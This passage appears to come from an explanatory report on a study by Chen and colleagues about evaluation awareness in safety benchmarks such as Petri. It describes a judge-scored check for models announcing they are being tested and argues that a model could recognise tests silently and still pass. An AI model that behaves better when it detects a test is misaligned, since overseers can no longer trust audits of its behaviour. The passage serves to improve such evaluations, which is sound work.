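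New test questions would show the same false gain if the model recognised them as tests equally often. The hidden benchmarks and Petri also have this limit. They differ from the search benchmarks in subject and format, which protects against many narrow tricks, but a model may be able to identify all of them as tests.

Chen and colleagues added a check for evaluation awareness to the three experiments that optimised Petri scores. For the two open models, a judge rated each conversation from 1 (no sign of awareness) to 10 (the model announces unprompted that it is being tested and explains how it knows). The evaluator rejected models that showed more awareness than before training. The untrained models averaged 1.000 and 1.002, so they almost never mentioned being tested.

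This check can catch a model that says it is being tested, but not one that recognises a test without saying so. A rating of 1.000 is therefore weak evidence that q is low. The check might even favour silent recognition, since a method that made the model notice tests without mentioning them would raise the score and pass. Chen and colleagues do not report that this happened. A stronger check would vary how realistic the scenarios look, keep the temptation to misbehave the same, and measure whether behaviour changes.

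They propose building evaluations that are realistic and hard for a model to recognise as tests, starting from examples of newly discovered failures. They acknowledge that they did not test whether their safety gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could change a model's behaviour after the audit.
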